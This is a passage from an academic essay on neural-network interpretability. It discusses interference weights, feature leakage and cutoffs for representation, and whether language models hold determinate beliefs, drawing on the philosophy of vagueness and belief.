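Leakage also creates misleading connections between features. In the earlier example, the contract feature leaked onto the French direction and raised the score of the word "le" by 1.55. A list of every connection from features to words would include this one from "contract" to "le", although "le" is no more likely in an English contract than in other English texts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this kind of connection an interference weight in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its results.

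Olah and colleagues doubt that interference weights are always smaller than real ones, because of a feature that Bricken and colleagues had found for base64, a way of writing data as text. The feature's real and spurious connections seemed to overlap in size. If they do overlap, we can't separate them by ignoring every connection below some size.

Researchers built a toy model in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the network has to imitate a known set of connections between features, so they could tell which weights were real and which were spurious. The two kinds overlapped heavily in size, so any size cutoff would either discard real connections or keep spurious ones. The researchers had searched for settings that produce this overlap, so the result shows that overlap can happen but not how common it is.

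They also trained a second network from a different random start. Real weights tended to be large in both networks, while a spurious weight in one was a poor predictor of the same weight in the other. This suggests a similar test for activations. If the French direction responds weakly to contracts in one network but not in another trained on the same data, the response is probably an accident of how the first network arranged its features. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on similar data can develop similar patterns of interference, so the same accidental response could appear in both.

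Olah and colleagues define a weight as real mainly by whether the network's loss rises when they delete that weight alone. Deleting a spurious weight leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it. In the toy model, they counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

The test takes too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model, since two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Olah and colleagues therefore tried measures that are easier to compute, such as the size of a weight, how often it has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These measures looked much more promising when judged by how much of the benefit to the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found, because many of the real weights they missed contributed little to that benefit.

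A spurious weight can still affect the network's output. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that such weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

### From connections to activations

We might try the same test on the English contract by removing its projection of 0.31 along the French direction. The projection is a real signal if the network's predictions get worse, and leakage if they stay the same or improve.

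The test is harder to run on an activation because features in the same vector overlap. Deleting the connection from "contract" to "le" leaves every other connection unchanged, but removing the French component from the contract's vector also removes part of the contract feature, whose projection falls from 1 to about 0.90. The predictions might then get worse only because the signal that the text is a contract is weaker. To avoid this, we would have to leave the vector alone and change only the input to the components that read the French direction.

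A connection exists on every input, so it makes sense to measure its effect on the average loss. The leak occurs on one text, and its effect there can be due to luck. For example, if the leak makes French words slightly more likely in an English contract, removing it could make the network worse at predicting "majeure" in "force majeure", although nothing had identified the phrase as French. A genuine signal can also fail the test, because removing the French feature might improve predictions of an English sentence quoted in a French article.

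Averaging over many texts with projections near 0.31 would even out this luck but also hide rare signals. In the earlier example, only one in 200 of these projections came from French. Removing all of them might improve the average loss even if it raised the loss on every text that contained French. We could do better by testing texts with an active contract feature separately from the rest. But then we use the rest of the activation vector to decide what the projection is, as in the whole-vector view, and the loss test only confirms the result.

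A more basic difficulty is that the test measures whether an activation helps. The constructive interference between "December" and "Christmas" would pass because it usually improves the reconstruction of "Christmas", even though the activation comes from a different word. Conversely, as with Harding's test for use, the test would classify a leak that made later layers treat an English text as French as noise, because removing it would improve the predictions. Yet we would also expect that improvement if the network had misrepresented the text. Failing to help is a good reason to think that a connection has no function, but a harmful activation could be either noise or a false representation, and the loss test can't distinguish between them.

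## Whether the lack of a single cutoff leaves content indeterminate

Neither the experiments nor the philosophical proposals agree on one projection value that separates representation from noise. This might not matter much, because we don't have to choose a cutoff if every reasonable one gives nearly the same list of represented features. The layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with 20 features active, shows when the lists are nearly the same.

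### How the count depends on the cutoff

For a cutoff $\tau$, the expected number of features whose projections reach it is

$$N(\tau) = (n-k)\,P(\text{leakage} \geq \tau) + k\,P(x + \text{leakage} \geq \tau).$$

The term with $n-k$ counts absent features that reach the cutoff through leakage alone, and the term with $k$ counts active features that reach it. If every active feature has strength 1, leakage has a standard deviation of 0.141. A cutoff of 0.3 is then 2.1 standard deviations above zero, so 1.7% of the 9,980 absent features, or 169, reach it, along with nearly all of the 20 active ones. If strengths are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of leakage falls to 0.082.

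| Cutoff | Features counted, all strengths 1 | Of these, absent | Features counted, strengths from 0 to 1 | Of these, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,410 | 2,390 | 1,120 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 805 | 785 | 87 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 189 | 169 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 20 | 0.06 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 19.7 | 0.004 | 6 | 0 |

Raising the cutoff slightly removes only the features whose projections lie just above the old value, so the count barely changes where there are few projections. When all strengths are 1, the projections of absent features cluster around 0 and those of active features around 1, with few in between. The expected count stays between 19 and 21 for every cutoff from about 0.53 to 0.77. The two researchers who preferred cutoffs of 0.58 and 0.67 would list exactly the same features for about 70% of inputs.

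When strengths vary, there is no such gap. The active features are spread over the whole range, about two for every 0.1, so the count keeps falling by about two for every 0.1 the cutoff rises above 0.4. The count equals 20 at a cutoff of about 0.27, but only because it includes about five absent features and leaves out about five active ones.

A wider layer would reduce the leakage, but the count would still depend on the cutoff. In 100,000 dimensions, almost no absent feature would reach 0.05, yet the count would fall from 19 at a cutoff of 0.05 to 10 at a cutoff of 0.5. We could put the cutoff just above the leakage and count nearly all 20 active features, but that assumes any activation, however weak, is enough to represent a feature. A real layer probably contains both on-off features and graded ones.

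An unsettled count could mean that "represents" is a vague word, that the answer depends on a reader or a purpose, or that there is a definite answer we don't know.

### Vagueness

A man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair isn't, although nobody can name the number of hairs at which baldness ends. We don't conclude that nobody is bald, or that everyone is slightly bald. The best argument for treating representation the same way is that it also has clear cases at both ends. A French feature at full strength that makes later layers predict French words clearly represents French, and a projection of 0.001 that changes nothing clearly doesn't. It would be surprising if a tiny change in the projection turned one kind of case into the other, but the two kinds are still different.

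Supervaluationism, one of the standard theories of vagueness, makes this more exact. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable cutoffs run from 0.3 to 0.5 and strengths vary. Then the layer definitely represents about 10 features, definitely doesn't represent about 9,985, and has about five borderline cases. It is still true that the layer either represents a borderline feature or doesn't, because every acceptable cutoff gives one answer or the other, but neither answer is true by itself because the cutoffs disagree.

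The weak point is the choice of 0.3 and 0.5 as the limits of the acceptable range, which are no easier to justify than a single cutoff. The choice also matters, because lowering the bottom limit to 0.2 raises the number of borderline features from about 5 to about 77, nearly all of them absent. A defender can reply that "acceptable" is vague too, as it is for cutoffs for baldness. This reply is consistent, but it leaves us unable to say how many borderline cases there are.

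Theories of content may need vague boundaries anyway. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning assembles by accident. On Nicholas Shea's theory, Swampman's internal states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from feedback. This seems unlikely to happen at one exact moment. Similarly, a network's French direction probably doesn't begin to mean French at a single training step.

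Even if the direction has a definite meaning by the end of training, it may still be vague whether the network represents that meaning when it processes a particular text. If the English contract's projection of 0.31 is a borderline case, there is no fact about whether the network represents the contract as French, and so no fact about whether it has made a mistake. If a text's projection falls below every acceptable cutoff, the network does not represent the text as French.

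### Relativity

A passenger sitting on a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the ground. The question "Is she moving?" is incomplete rather than vague, because it has a definite answer once we say what the motion is relative to.

Differences between readers can make representation relative in the same way. Suppose one component reads every feature with a bias of −0.3 and another with a bias of −0.5. When feature strengths vary, about 15 features affect the first component and about 10 affect the second. Both counts are exact on any given input, and they don't conflict. This is the best argument for relativity, because specifying the reader removes the borderline cases, whereas no extra detail about a man's scalp tells us whether he is bald. A projection of 0.4 is above the first component's threshold but below the second's, so on this view we can't call it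 sub-threshold without saying which component we mean.

Philosophers have a more general worry that the facts about a system may not determine what it thinks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes David Lewis's version of the problem, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. If two interpretations fit all the facts equally well, content seems to be relative to the interpretation. Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate in this way, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with the information a state carries.

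Even together, the information carried and the downstream response may not settle whether an activation of 0.31 represents French. The information could suggest that it doesn't, while a sensitive downstream component responds as it would to a weak French signal.

Relativity to a reader is also easier to accept than relativity to an interpreter, because readers are part of the network and affect what it does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* accepts some relativity to an interpreter. It requires a model to represent truth uniformly across subjects, and says that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available to researchers. A better probe could therefore make a representation count as uniform without any change in the model. This is reasonable for criteria meant to help people study models, but as an account of what the model itself represents, it has the same problem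 as letting each researcher's costs set the cutoff.

### Ignorance

A third diagnosis is that there is a definite answer but we don't know it. Epistemicists hold this about vague words in general. They think some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although nobody could ever find out which. They argue mainly that the alternatives require changes to ordinary logic, or at least to ordinary assumptions about truth. Many people find the view incredible because nothing in how we use "bald" seems able to pick out one number.

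The case for ignorance is better in networks because there is an obvious candidate for the hidden fact, namely which features are active. In the example, exactly 20 features are active, whatever their strengths. A cutoff of 0.3 gives a count of 15 because cutoffs detect active features imperfectly. Similarly, the number of fish in a lake is determinate even though the number caught depends on the mesh of the net. On this view, a weak French signal below a researcher's cutoff would represent French even though the researcher missed it, and the English contract's 0.31 would represent nothing about French at any cutoff.

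But whether a feature is active is a fact about where part of the vector came from, and it isn't obvious that being active is the same as being represented. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The number of letters is as definite as the number of active features, and we could be ignorant of it too, but it isn't a fact about what the pond represents.

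A defender can point out that an earlier layer of the network wrote the French feature, whereas the letters came from outside the pond. This difference is real, but relying on it would make a signal count as representing French even if, as discussed earlier, no later component could recover it. What an earlier layer wrote may not be definite in a trained network either. Neurons with smooth activation functions rarely output exactly zero, so an earlier layer may add a tiny amount along thousands of directions on every input. We would then need a cutoff for how much writing counts.

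None of the three diagnoses fits every case. If French is always either absent or at strength 1, then given a projection of 0.6, there is a fact about whether the feature is active, but we don't know it. If we know that a feature is active at exactly 0.2 and still can't say whether that is enough to count as representing something, there may be nothing more to discover about its strength. When the only reader has a sharp threshold, we can say whether the feature passes it, and the answer is relative to that reader. When every reader responds smoothly, vagueness seems the best description.

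### From an active feature to a belief

Chalmers distinguishes concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*, and both from attitudes toward propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing them. An active feature may correspond to any of these or to none. A feature for "the text is in French" is close to a proposition because it attributes a property to the current text, while a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't attribute a property to anything. Chalmers adds that a feature for sycophancy, which is active when a model flatters its user, need not involve the concept of sycophancy, since people can be sycophantic without having the concept.

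We can know which concepts are active without knowing which propositions the network represents. If Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, features for two names and two countries may be active, and the same four would be active if Greg and Maria changed places. The network also has to encode who lives in which country. Chalmers describes recent work by Feng and colleagues that uses separate probes to find names and countries, then another probe to determine which ones belong together. This example has four concepts and two propositions. With ten people in ten different countries, there would be 20 concepts, 100 possible pairings and ten true propositions about where people live. The number of active features is therefore a poor guide to the number of represented propositions, even when a cutoff settles exactly which features are active.

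The network must also take the right attitude to a proposition before it counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* looks for an internal way of marking claims as true or false, and proposes four requirements for this marking to be belief-like:

- It must be accurate on claims that the model should know.
- It must be coherent, so that it changes appropriately when a sentence is negated and stays the same when someone rewords it.
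- It must work in the same way across different subjects.
- The model must use it to decide what to output.

Coherence has proved difficult for probes. One set of probes identified true statements about common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when researchers added negated sentences. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

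A typical leak of 0.1 along the French direction would rarely meet these requirements. To behave like a belief that the text is in French, it would have to make the model less confident that the text is in English and less confident that it is not in French, and it would have to affect answers to questions about the language. So even if the liberal view is right and the layer slightly represents thousands of absent features, that doesn't mean the model has thousands of false beliefs.

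However, if the model marks truth along a direction, other features can interfere with that direction too. If the marking expresses a degree of confidence, a little interference changes the confidence only slightly, and we don't need a cutoff. But if we count beliefs as simply present or absent, we do need one, and what the model believes can depend on which cutoff we choose. Suppose a model believes whatever it considers at least 90% likely, and it gives two independent claims a probability of 92% each. It believes both claims but not their conjunction, which has a probability of about 85%. With a cutoff of 80%, it would believe all three.

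### Whether the number of beliefs is unsettled too

The number of beliefs a person has is also unsettled, for reasons unrelated to leakage. Chalmers observes that someone who believes a proposition $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, which would give them infinitely many beliefs. Nor is it clear whether a person who thinks that dogs and cats have fur has one belief or two. These uncertainties about the count don't cast doubt on whether the person holds a particular belief, such as that dogs have fur.

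Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. Inspector Clouseau, who believes that the hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, might infer that the butler is lying from either belief or from both. We assume that there is a fact about which he used, even if he has held both beliefs for years.

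Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a network that had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, trained to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". Every weight helped store information about many sentences, and no part of the network stored any one of them. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about a particular sentence played a role in a particular judgment. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs as common sense understands them.

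Yet the number of sentences that their network classified as true was definite. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones, so every cutoff between 0.1 and 0.9 gives a count of ten. A network can therefore give a definite number of verdicts even if we can't find a matching number of parts inside it. Ramsey and colleagues deny, however, that verdicts are enough for belief.

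Ramsey and colleagues also concede that a hidden but discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument. Superposed features look like a candidate, because researchers can often weaken one feature while leaving most of the others nearly unchanged. A single activation pattern can also carry 20 features, which partly answers the complaint that a network has only one pattern at a time. But Ramsey and colleagues also object that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern disappears when the network moves on to another input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you rarely think about it.

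Chalmers distinguishes active judgments from standing beliefs. In a network, activations would encode judgments and weights would encode standing beliefs, so a cutoff on projections applies at most to the judgments. The evidence for discrete standing beliefs is mixed. Researchers have edited a language model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advises people to fly to Rome to see it. But given a prompt about a tower in Rome, the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

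In some tasks, the number of propositions is fixed in advance. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%, or about one square per board. If the model represents the whole board, it represents the state of 64 squares on every turn, regardless of how many feature directions it uses or where we set the cutoff for each.

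An unsettled feature makes a belief unsettled only if it also makes the model's behavior unsettled. Suppose the projection for French is 0.4 and researchers can't agree whether this is enough to represent French. If a later layer rounds the value, or the model uses other evidence of the language in the text, the model may still answer questions about the language consistently, however we phrase them. There is then a good case that it has a definite belief about the language, even though it was unclear whether the earlier layer represented French. If its answers change with the wording, Chalmers would say that it makes different judgments at different times, not that it has one stable belief. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but only inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires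 require. If models lack these dispositions, they have no beliefs, whichever cutoff we choose.
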